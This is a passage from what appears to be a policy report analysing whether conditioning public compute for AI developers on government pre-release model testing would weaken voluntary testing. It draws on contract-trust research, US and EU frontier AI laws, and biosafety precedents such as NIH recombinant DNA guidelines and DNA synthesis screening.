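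Part of that drop must come from the refusal itself, since a partner who rejects a contract after using it twice looks as if they plan to take advantage. A compute contract that expired on an agreed date would not raise that suspicion. But the day-care parents did not return to their old habits when the fine ended, and compute contracts also end. Even under the wording suggested earlier, the terms lapse 24 months after the developer last uses public compute. An institute that had relied on its contractual rights for several years might then find that nobody at the company felt obliged to answer its emails.

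OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have one advantage over the players in that game, because they have already cooperated voluntarily for years. Gaechter, Kessler and Koenigstein found in laboratory experiments that incentive contracts did no lasting harm to people who had experienced voluntary cooperation first. A startup whose first contact with an institute was a clause in its compute award would not have that history, and it is the kind of company most likely to want the compute.

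### Contracts between companies

Unlike students and parents, who act for themselves, a developer has a legal department. Companies constantly write contracts with each other and do not usually take offence. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) points out that companies often govern a relationship by both contract and trust, and that researchers have long argued over whether the contract weakens the trust.

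The best-known evidence that contracts don't weaken goodwill comes from Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, who surveyed senior managers, according to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), they found that companies with more detailed contracts also relied more on informal cooperation, and that companies using both tended to get better results. They argue that a contract limits what can go wrong, which gives each side the confidence to be generous about the rest.

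Cao and Lumineau (2015) came to a similar view in *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance*, a meta-analysis of 149 studies covering about 33,000 business relationships. On average, contracts, trust and shared norms were positively correlated, and companies that combined them reported better relationships and less cheating.

Nobody assigned the contracts in these studies at random. Two companies that already trust each other may plan a larger project, and a larger project needs a longer contract. Most of the data also comes from managers describing their own relationships. There is some support from a laboratory experiment, however. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) varied trust and enforcement separately and found that the two can reinforce each other, with better enforcement greatly increasing the gains from trade where trust was already high.

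#### Which clauses do the damage

The clauses of a contract may not all have the same effect on goodwill. Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, studied a Western European law firm's files on 102 disputes between companies. They sorted each contract's clauses into two groups. Coordination clauses help two willing parties work together, for example by requiring regular written reports or prompt notice of any departure from the plan. Control clauses protect one party from the other, through rights to terminate or sue and limits on the use of secrets. Malhotra and Lumineau also read 2,293 messages the companies exchanged during the disputes, and coded each for signs of trust in the other side's goodwill or competence.

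Each additional control clause was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the share of messages showing trust in the other side's goodwill, and a rise of about six points in the share showing trust in its competence. Each additional coordination clause was associated with a rise of about 16 points in the share showing trust in competence, but had no clear association with trust in goodwill. Companies were more likely to want to keep working together after the dispute if their contract had more coordination clauses, and less likely if it had more control clauses.

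These companies were already in disputes serious enough to hire lawyers, so the figures may not apply to a partnership that is going well. Most of the clause suggested earlier is coordination, including the notice before release, the description of later changes and the institute's report by a fixed day. The repayment, the exclusion from future awards and the right to withhold chip-hours are control. The figures still suggest that a funder worried about goodwill should cut penalties before procedures.

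Malhotra and Lumineau count confidentiality as control because it usually protects one company from another's misuse of its secrets. This classification fits testing agreements badly, because there the developer is mainly the one that wants confidentiality, and it would be offended if the clause were missing.

### When the future keeps a promise alive

Trust may also rest on self-interest. A company may keep an informal promise because it expects to deal with the same partner for years and doesn't want to spoil the relationship. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed that a formal contract can undermine this kind of promise by leaving the parties with an acceptable arrangement even if the promise is broken.

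Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer could save $20 million during one important launch by giving the testers only the bare minimum, with no engineers to help them and no list of weaknesses. Call this one-time gain *T*. The institute would notice and stop doing the developer favours, such as informally warning it about new kinds of attack. Suppose this loses the developer $8 million a year, and call that yearly loss *D*.

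The developer cares less about money next year than about money now. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today (δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1), then losing *D* every year from next year onwards costs

δ*D* + δ²*D* + δ³*D* + … = δ*D* / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if this is at least as large as *T*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ *T* / (*T* + *D*).

With *T* = 20 and *D* = 8, the threshold is 20/28, or about 0.71. Suppose a contract then requires the institute to send the developer a proper report on every model it tests, whether or not the two sides are on good terms. The developer still loses the favours if it stops being helpful, but it keeps the report, so *D* falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 20/24, or about 0.83. A developer with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore help the testers under the memorandum but not under the contract, even if the contract caused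 no offence.

The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the relationship will end. If the developer values next year's dollar at 90 cents but sees only an 85% chance that the institute will still exist in a recognisable form, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. That is high enough to sustain cooperation without the contract but not with it. The chance may be lower than 85%, given the recent upheaval at the US institute.

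A contract can also reduce *T*, because a developer that expects a penalty gains less by letting the testers down. With *D* at 4, a penalty that halves *T* to 10 returns the threshold to 0.71. But a penalty applies only to written duties, so it would reduce the gain from withholding a model but not the gain from withholding a frank conversation. The contract could therefore make access to models more secure while making developers less candid.

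A compute contract wouldn't necessarily lower *D*. If the state considered a developer's whole record with the testers before awarding more compute, an unhelpful developer would have more to lose than under a memorandum. Raising *D* to 12 would lower the threshold to 20/32, or about 0.63. But the record would be hard to judge fairly, because helpfulness is a matter of opinion and officials could give a low mark to punish a company they disliked for other reasons.

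In experiments, Gaechter and colleagues found that when people dealt with each other repeatedly, the prospect of future dealings greatly increased voluntary cooperation and made explicit incentives unnecessary.

### Keeping the memorandum

The state can combine a contract with an informal promise. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2012) let people in a laboratory make simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract in each game included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to do whatever was best for both sides. Kessler and Leider think such agreements work by setting a norm that people dislike breaking.

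Another experiment suggests that unenforceable terms can do better than partly enforceable ones. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006) compared two markets for one-off deals, one in which no contract was binding and one in which contracts bound some of the players. Standard theory predicts no trade in the first and full trade in the second, but there was more trade when no contract was binding.

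A funder could apply this by leaving the memorandum in force beside the testing clause. The clause would cover access, dates and reports, while the memorandum would cover prototypes, regular meetings and known weaknesses in its current friendly, unenforceable language. Lawyers commonly add an "entire agreement" term, under which the contract replaces all earlier understandings between the parties. This could spoil the arrangement, because a developer's staff could fairly read it as notice that the old understandings are over. The term should make an exception for the memorandum.

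### Why developers cooperate

How a developer would react to a contract depends on why it agrees to testing now. Some of its people may believe that testing prevents harm. The company may want a good reputation with the public and its customers, or hope that voluntary testing will prevent compulsory testing. It also gets free criticism from people with classified knowledge, which is useful whatever its other reasons.

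| Motive | Likely response to a testing clause | Help most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Carries on, and may welcome a duty that binds rivals, but resents a clause that assumes bad faith | Candour |
| Reputation | Gets no credit for access it owes, so looks for visible ways to exceed the contract | Anything the public can't see |
| Fear of regulation | Does the minimum if the clause seems to replace a law, and more if a law still seems likely | Everything outside the clause |
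| Free criticism | Keeps sharing whatever helps testers find flaws in its products | Tests that are useful only to the government |

The timing of the agreements is some evidence about these motives. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their American memoranda while California's SB 1047 could still have become law, which fits fear of regulation. But the cooperation deepened in 2025, after the bill had failed and an administration that disliked regulating AI had taken office, so fear of American law can't be the whole explanation. The companies may also have feared European law, since the EU's duties on the largest models began to apply in August 2025, and they may have hoped to sell more to governments.

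If developers volunteer for testing to protect their reputation, a contract would be fairly likely to crowd out their goodwill. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole argue that paying for a generous act spoils the good impression it makes, because onlookers can no longer tell generosity from greed. A developer that submits a model under contract is only doing what it agreed to do. Publishing the dates of access would help, because a developer could then show that it gave testers, say, 40 working days when the contract required 25.

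People in a company have different motives, however, and a contract could change which of them decide. The safety team mainly handles a memorandum, and its members tend to believe in testing and may know the testers personally. A contract with a repayment clause would also involve the legal and finance departments, which in the United States would have to consider the False Claims Act. A sensible lawyer would tell the engineers to answer the testers' questions accurately but volunteer nothing, because a frank email about a weakness could later become evidence.

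This seems more likely than resentment to make a testing clause damage goodwill, and the problem gets worse as the penalties get larger. The funder could reduce it by promising in the contract not to use anything a developer volunteers during testing as evidence of a breach. The promise could not safely cover fraud, so the developer's lawyers would still have some reason for caution, but they could worry less about ordinary mistakes.

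### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic continued voluntary testing with the US government while another part of their relationship collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. President Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in early May.

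The hostility also affected the testing institute. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to run it, but lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly been worried about his ties to Anthropic.

Nothing public suggests that Anthropic had to stay in its testing agreement at this point, but it renegotiated the agreement rather than leaving. NIST notes that evaluators from across government may take part in the institute's tests through a task force on AI and national security, and Anthropic still chose to stay. The Defense Department was a member of that task force when the institute set it up in 2024, so Anthropic may have been showing unreleased models to colleagues of the officials it was suing.

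Anthropic's bitter contract dispute with the Pentagon does not seem to have destroyed its goodwill towards the whole government, which is mildly reassuring about testing clauses. But the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic in a dispute over how the armed forces could use a model, not over testing, and the institute belongs to another department. Both versions of the agreement are also secret, so nobody outside can tell whether Anthropic's engineers became less forthcoming, which is the kind of damage we would expect from crowding out.

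Anthropic also had reasons to stay besides goodwill. It was in court against the government, and a company in that position benefits from looking cooperative. According to Tom's Hardware, the day before NIST announced the new agreements, reports appeared that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models, prompted by Anthropic's own Mythos model. Leaving the voluntary scheme that week would have helped anyone who wanted a compulsory one.

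The events of September support the same conclusion. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, apparently because the White House had asked it to, even though it had no known quarrel with the institute and the UK government had treated it well. Yet it had kept cooperating with the US government, which was trying to remove its products from federal offices. Dependence on Washington explains both decisions better than gratitude or resentment does.

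## Would testing look optional to everyone else?

Testing could look optional, especially if the clause binds only small companies. A large developer that takes no public compute might conclude that testing is a condition of a subsidy and so doesn't apply to it. Public supercomputers are too small to attract the largest developers, but federal land with a power supply could, and a clause that bound OpenAI would more likely put pressure on its rivals to accept testing than give them an excuse to avoid it. California, New York and the EU all have laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to submit models for government testing before release.

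### Who would sign

A developer will accept a testing clause if the compute is worth more to it than the trouble testing causes, that is, if

*V* > *D* + *qL* + *rB*.

Here *V* is what the compute saves the developer compared with its next-best source, and *D* is the cost of any extra delay. The chance that testing leaks a secret is *q*, and *L* is the loss if it does. The chance that testers find something bad is *r*, and *B* is the developer's resulting loss from repairs, lost sales or embarrassment. Only extra costs count, so a developer that already gives an institute three weeks with each model would lose only two more under a five-week clause. Free criticism from skilled testers offsets some of the cost.

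The startup with a $4 million award might expect testing to cost it $1.7 million: $1 million from delay, $0.2 million from a 1% chance of a $20 million leak, and $0.5 million from a 10% chance of a finding that costs it $5 million (all invented figures). The award is worth more than that, so it signs. A company that loses $5 million for each day a launch slips would lose $70 million from a two-week delay, before counting the risk of leaks. At $2 per chip-hour, the state would have to give it every chip in Isambard-AI for about nine months to make up for that.

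Developers seem to care about delay. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) cites reports that drafts of the June 2026 executive order included a review of up to 90 days. The final order reduced this to 30 days, and officials reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns.

The condition also affects which companies sign, and a testing clause would tend to attract the developers whose models need it least. A developer that expects testers to find serious problems has a high *r* and probably a high *B*, so it has the most reason to stay out. One with careful engineers and a long history with the institute gives up very little by signing. Insurers have the reverse problem, because the people most eager to buy insurance are often the most likely to claim.

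### How far public compute reaches

Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, each roughly equal to one Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, or 140 times as many. Prometheus could use up the startup's whole award of 2 million chip-hours in under three hours. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies own all the sites that have held the record.

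The University of Bristol also bans commercial use of Isambard-AI, so *V* is close to zero for a company that wants to sell its model, however many hours Bristol offers.

Federal land is much more attractive to the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the biggest operating site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, could supply about 1.04 gigawatts to its computing hardware. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had secured about 8 gigawatts at a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the former Portsmouth uranium plant. OpenAI expects to use some of this power for "frontier training". SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, will build and own the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years.

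A clause in the federal lease might still not cover the first models trained on the campus, which will include both private land and land that the Energy Department controls. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings will stand on the federal part. SB Energy's permit applications show several data centres on a little over 1,000 acres of private land, which it has options to buy. A company with adjoining private and federal land can also respond to an unwelcome lease term by putting more of its buildings on the private side.

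The Energy Department's other sites are smaller but still large by today's standards. At Paducah, the department offers land with transmission lines, water and fibre, and NextEra Energy plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at or near the campus. The department has not named an AI developer that will use the site. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes the lease under negotiation in South Carolina as "phased". If each phase must be agreed separately, the government would have more than one chance to add a testing term.

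| Source of compute | Size | Whom a testing clause could bind |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | About 5,400 chips | Universities; companies doing non-commercial work |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 2 gigawatts of on-site generation planned | Amentum, and its customers if the lease requires it |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts planned | Brookfield, and its customers if the lease requires it |
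| Pike County, Ohio | About 10 gigawatts planned, partly on private land | SB Energy, and OpenAI if the lease requires it |
| New Carlisle (private, for comparison) | About 1 gigawatt operating | Nobody |

A developer of OpenAI's size could probably accept such a term if the site got it power sooner than any alternative. If it released four models a year and each lost $70 million to the extra delay, the clause would cost it $280 million a year. That is a lot of money, but the Paducah project alone involves more than $100 billion of private investment. To win support in one Ohio county, OpenAI and SB Energy have already promised local benefits that OpenAI values at more than $160 million, although over half of that is credit for one of OpenAI's own products.

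But it has alternatives. Epoch AI lists a planned OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the Emirati company G42, that would have computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s by 2028. A government that asks for too much may lose the tenant to another government.

### How a clause could lower the baseline

Today, a company that refuses testing lacks a good excuse. Its main competitors have submitted models without being paid, and journalists can ask why it won't do the same. A testing clause might weaken this pressure.

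When the state offers compute in exchange for testing, it implies that testing is optional, because people don't usually give something in return for what they are already owed. The directors of a company that takes no compute may then ask why it should take part in testing for nothing when its competitors get compute for doing so. If the company stops taking part, it can explain that testing belongs to a subsidy programme it never joined. This sounds reasonable, so outsiders blame the company less, and the next company finds it easier to stop too.

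At this stage, companies are blamed less for skipping testing, even if outsiders reason perfectly well. Imagine 20 developers outside the contract, of which 16 are careful and 4 are careless. At first, 14 of the careful developers and one of the careless ones submit their models for testing. Three of the five companies that skip testing are careless, so an outsider who sees a company skip should think there is a 60% chance that it is careless. Suppose six more careful companies then stop testing because of the clause. Three of the 11 companies that skip are now careless, so the chance falls to 27%. Skipping a test has become weak evidence of carelessness, and a fair-minded journalist would blame a company less for it.

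Government contracting offers examples of both outcomes. American firms that build for the federal government must generally pay the wages that prevail in the area, and nobody criticises a private builder for paying less. Governments also commonly refuse contracts to firms that haven't paid their taxes, but no firm concludes that it can stop paying tax if it doesn't want a contract, because the tax is due anyway. Frontier testing is more like the wage rule, since no general law requires it.

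The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the offer would teach developers that testing is optional. In the United States they already know this, because the framework in the June 2026 order is explicitly voluntary. They also know that the White House has other ways to stop a release, so a lease in Ohio would hardly convince them that they could ignore the government. Britain has more to lose, because its access rests on an expectation that ministers have described since Bletchley as an agreement. A clause that paid for access could suggest that no such agreement existed.

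Who signs also matters. If the clause bound only universities and startups, testing would look like something for organisations that need help, and the companies with the most dangerous models would have no duty to test. If OpenAI signed, a rival that refused would have to explain why it held itself to a lower standard than the market leader. The Ohio lease therefore matters more to the voluntary baseline than many supercomputer awards, provided the public can read the testing term.

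### How a clause could raise it

A published contract also lets everyone else see what a reasonable test involves, which the American memoranda can't do because no outsider has read them. A bank choosing an AI supplier rarely has anyone who knows how long testers need with a model, but it can ask whether the supplier met the government's standard terms. An insurer can ask the same question on its application form, and a legislator can copy the contract's definitions into a bill.

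Legislators do copy in this way. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 asked companies to publish safety frameworks, and 16 months later California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). In the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice but that not all developers reported enough. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, repeats that finding almost word for word, along with California's definition of catastrophic risk.

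Neither of the two states made government testing compulsory, even though by 2025 the same companies had been giving models to government testers for more than a year. Part of the reason may be that the Seoul text was online and the memoranda were secret. It may also matter that disclosure is cheaper than testing and annoys companies less, and that a state government doesn't have the classified knowledge that federal testers use. California had also just seen a stricter bill, SB 1047, fail. According to the California State Assembly, it would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down, and risk assessments subject to third-party auditing.

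The history supports part of the hopeful argument, that a clear public standard can spread quickly from companies to one state and then another. But in this case companies had announced the standard themselves. A legislature may be less impressed by a term that a startup accepted in return for free chips.

Private advisers also pay attention to voluntary government schemes. Pillsbury recommends that developers keep records of how they evaluate models and decide to release them, partly because they may have to explain themselves to customers, regulators or business partners. It also suggests that boards consider whether to take part in the voluntary federal review. A contract clause with specific numbers would give those boards a standard to measure their companies against.

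### What existing laws require

These laws apply whatever compute a developer uses. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025; Commission enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
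| Government test before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Own assessment | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes |
| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | Mainly the regulator |

#### California

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover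 some of the internal use that a testing clause based on release would miss.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the act only against fairly egregious violations. That seems right for the risk assessments. The state can easily see that a report is missing, but without testing the model, it would struggle to tell whether a published result was wrong.

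#### New York

The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its publication duties closely follow California's. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time it omits a required document, makes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million each time after that.

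The supervising department can also make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes its power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That might let the department demand more detail about outside tests, but reading it as a power to demand a model would be a stretch.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks it finds. Companies send their EU disclosures directly to regulators but publish their California disclosures on their own websites, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, points out. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, for instance if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, but the provider doesn't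 have to wait for this evaluation before releasing the model.

The accompanying code of practice goes further and normally expects outside evaluators, though these can be private. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the act in some other way, which largely avoids the signalling problem.

#### Where the laws and a testing clause meet

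The American laws and a testing clause on public supercomputers would cover almost entirely different organisations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, reaching the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Isambard-AI would need roughly 18 months with every chip running, and Prometheus less than four days. California's law avoids "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", as its legislature intended, but a clause on public supercomputers would put the most intrusive duty on the smallest developers. A company above the threshold could fairly conclude that lawmakers had considered its risks and decided that disclosure was enough.

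New York's law exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and it exempts Empire AI, the consortium that runs the state's public AI computers. A testing clause in Empire AI's access terms would cover models that the law does not. California may get a similar opportunity, since SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

The state laws may not last in their current form. Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan draft in Congress, released around the time of the June order, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Such a measure would probably not affect a testing clause in a federal lease, because the clause would not be a state law.

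### How to tell which effect is stronger

The most direct evidence would be the share of models that developers outside the contract submit for government testing, before and after the clause takes effect. If the share fell, the signal that testing is optional would be the likely cause. If it rose, or if outsiders began giving testers the 25 working days that the contract requires, the published standard would be the better explanation.

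Until recently nobody outside government could have calculated that share, because no public list of frontier models and their tests existed. California's reports now supply most of this information, including each model's release date and how much outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require developers to identify those evaluators, so a researcher would have to ask whether any of them worked for a government.

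The sample will be small. Suppose developers outside the contract released 40 covered models in the year before the clause and submitted 28 of them (70%) for testing, then released 40 the next year and submitted 20 (50%). The standard error of that 20-point drop is about 11 points, so it would not quite reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence would be even weaker because several models would come from the same company, whose decisions about them are related.

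The clause's effect will be hard to isolate because the RAISE Act begins in January 2027 and the White House could alter its own review at any point. Ideally a researcher would compare developers in a country that had adopted a clause with developers in one that hadn't, but most frontier developers are American and answer to the same White House. The Energy Department could help by introducing the clause at one site a year before the others, although companies outside the contract could read the first lease and react before the other sites adopted the clause.

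Companies' statements would also be useful evidence. If a developer justified refusing testing by saying that it takes no public compute, that would be good evidence for the signalling argument, because it had little reason to use that excuse before the clause existed. To find evidence for the other side, a researcher could search purchasing terms, insurance forms and legislative bills for the contract's definitions. An unusual threshold, such as 100,000 chip-hours, would be easy to trace.

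An experiment could test the signalling argument's claim about blame before anyone signed a lease. Researchers could ask a few hundred journalists, investors and corporate buyers to judge a hypothetical company that released a model without government testing. Half, chosen at random, would also learn that the company's rivals accept testing in return for public compute. If that half judged the company less harshly, the argument would have some support. The study would be cheap, though people may act differently in a real case. Voluntary rules in biology and on the internet have become conditions in the past, and those cases show what organisations did.

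### Designs that protect the baseline

The simplest protection is a sentence in the contract saying that it does not imply testing is optional for everyone else. The RAISE Act has a similar term, which makes its duties "cumulative" with duties under other law. A funder that copied those words exactly would leave voluntary promises unprotected, because they are not duties under other law, so the contract would have to mention voluntary promises too.

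The clause could read, "The Government expects every developer of a frontier model to submit it for testing before release, whether or not the developer receives public support. This clause adds remedies to that expectation and does not replace it."

Such a sentence is easy to write, so a company might not take it seriously. It would be more convincing if officials acted on it, for instance by publicly asking why a developer with no compute contract had skipped a test. An American department might also hesitate to write "expects every developer" while the President's order stresses that testing is voluntary. A British department could easily write it, since ministers already use this kind of language.

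A public register would give the sentence some force. The institute could list each frontier model released in the past year, whether it had received the model before release, and for how many days. Developers with and without contracts would appear in the same list, so readers could see which companies had skipped testing, including those that received no subsidy. The register would need the developers' consent, or at least agreements that don't forbid publication, and the US institute currently publishes very little.

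Under another design, a funder could let applicants choose between signing the testing clause and making an equivalent promise in their published frameworks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework promised government testing of every frontier model, skipping a test would break state law, whatever compute the developer had used. The framework option would suit large developers and would cover models that no compute contract could cover.

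The weakness of this approach is that a developer can rewrite its framework, which both states allow if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The contract could require the developer to keep the promise in place while it uses the compute. Making the promise should remain optional, at least in the United States. A condition that forced a company to adopt a policy for all its models, including those with no government involvement, would look uncomfortably like the one the Supreme Court struck down in the HIV case.

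The most thorough solution is for a government to require every frontier developer to allow basic testing, such as 20 working days of black-box access before release, and to use compute to reward only those that do more. This could include grey-box access, testing during training, or access to models that the company uses only internally. Nobody could then mistake basic testing for a condition of a subsidy, because companies without one would have to allow it too.

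This needs a law, or a voluntary agreement that nearly every developer has signed. The EU comes closest, although its law requires evaluation without requiring a government to do it. The signalling problem would also remain, but it would apply to extras beyond basic access. Anthropic and OpenAI already give testers safeguard designs and early prototypes for free, and rewarding such extras might persuade the companies that they are worth withholding. Losing them would matter, but less than losing basic access. The reward would again appeal mostly to companies that need compute, so a rich developer would probably meet the requirement and ignore the offer.

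## What happened when other voluntary rules became conditions?

Tying a safety rule to money or access has worked best where the regulated party badly needed what it got in return. American universities follow safety rules for genetic engineering partly because they depend on federal grants, and many companies without such grants follow them too. DNA manufacturers prepared for a federal screening condition in 2024, and the field kept building its own tests after President Trump withdrew the condition. Companies that run internet domains turned some of their promises into contract terms, but the organisation holding the contracts came to doubt that it could enforce all of those terms. None of these cases was an experiment, and these industries differ from AI in important ways, so the parallels are suggestive at best.

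### Genetic engineering and federal grants

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. When the technique was new, nobody knew whether a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and the next year scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the precautions into guidelines in 1976. For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and of biological containment, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Biosafety committees at each university oversee the work.

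The guidelines for recombinant DNA research are not a regulation, but *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution receiving any federal money for such research must apply them to all of it, including privately funded projects. A university therefore can't avoid the rules by paying for a risky experiment with other money. A compute contract that covers only models trained on public chips would let a developer avoid its terms by training a risky model on other chips.

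It is hard to tell how much the condition improved compliance, because scientists had relied on voluntary restraint alone for only about two years before it. The penalties are stronger than any in an AI testing memorandum. NIH can suspend or end its funding for a project that breaks the guidelines and for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution, or require its prior approval for each project.

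The best-known penalty was against Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 he treated two patients, in Israel and Italy, with cells carrying recombinant DNA, without the approval his university required. NIH withdrew some of his funding and supervised his later research more closely. It could penalize him for work done abroad because he depended on its grants. One case doesn't show how often NIH penalizes anyone, but a university with hundreds of other grants at risk probably complies without frequent penalties.

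#### Companies that took no grants

Private companies were free to ignore the NIH guidelines, but in the early years many voluntarily sent NIH details of their recombinant DNA work for approval. NIH (1997) observed that private organisations in the United States and abroad had "elected to follow" the guidelines. *Pathogen Security* also describes their use spreading beyond government-funded institutions. None of these sources gives a count, so the share of companies that did not participate is unknown, and those that wrote to NIH were presumably the more careful ones.

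The companies' compliance is mild evidence against the worry that a condition makes safety look optional to everyone it doesn't bind. But they had other reasons to comply. Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and some states and towns had passed their own rules. The federal bills failed partly because the guidelines were working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, so a company that followed them was also helping to prevent a federal law.

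NIH also made it easy for companies to follow its guidelines. The section on voluntary compliance in the edition published in the Federal Register (1994) offered companies NIH's review and protection for their trade secrets. A testing institute could similarly offer its standard terms to developers that receive no public compute.

#### Why goodwill lasted

There is little sign that the condition made scientists less willing to cooperate. They had written much of it themselves, and it became less of a burden over time. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* recounts that as researchers came to understand the risks better, NIH relaxed the rules, exempted some kinds of experiment and handed more of the administration to local committees. AI developers can't count on similar relief, because their models are becoming more capable and testers will probably want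 more time and deeper access with each generation.

But the committees themselves have changed. *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* reports that outside services ran 35% of the committees registered with NIH in 2019 and 60% in 2021. Gene therapy trials had spread to small clinics that had no committee, so the clinics paid outside services to run one. A hired committee may be competent, and a small clinic could hardly assemble its own. Still, these clinics now buy their safety review, unlike the scientists at Asilomar, who worried about their own experiments.

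### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom-made DNA online. To keep dangerous material from the wrong people, manufacturers can compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Manufacturers began doing this voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) identifies Blue Heron Biotech as one of the first, having agreed to try out screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. Seven manufacturers formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for sensible rules before anything bad happened. It relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

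Competition then nearly lowered the standard. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check. Critics thought it weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers had dropped it by September. Two months later the same two manufacturers helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required a human expert to review suspicious orders. No government had required any of this. Voluntary AI testing relies on similar pressure from competitors and critics.

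The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found compliance was widespread. But companies that complied didn't always catch dangerous orders. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested were willing to supply disguised DNA from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of those companies belonged to the consortium. The consortium called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and argued that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

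#### The condition that lasted nine days

The 2015 report had suggested strengthening screening by restricting where federally funded scientists could buy synthetic DNA. They buy so much of it that suppliers would have a strong incentive to screen. The White House adopted the idea in its 2024 framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page, describes how scientists had to buy from suppliers that met the framework as a condition of federal life sciences funding. The suppliers had no contract with the government and only had to attest that they complied.

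According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 and covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

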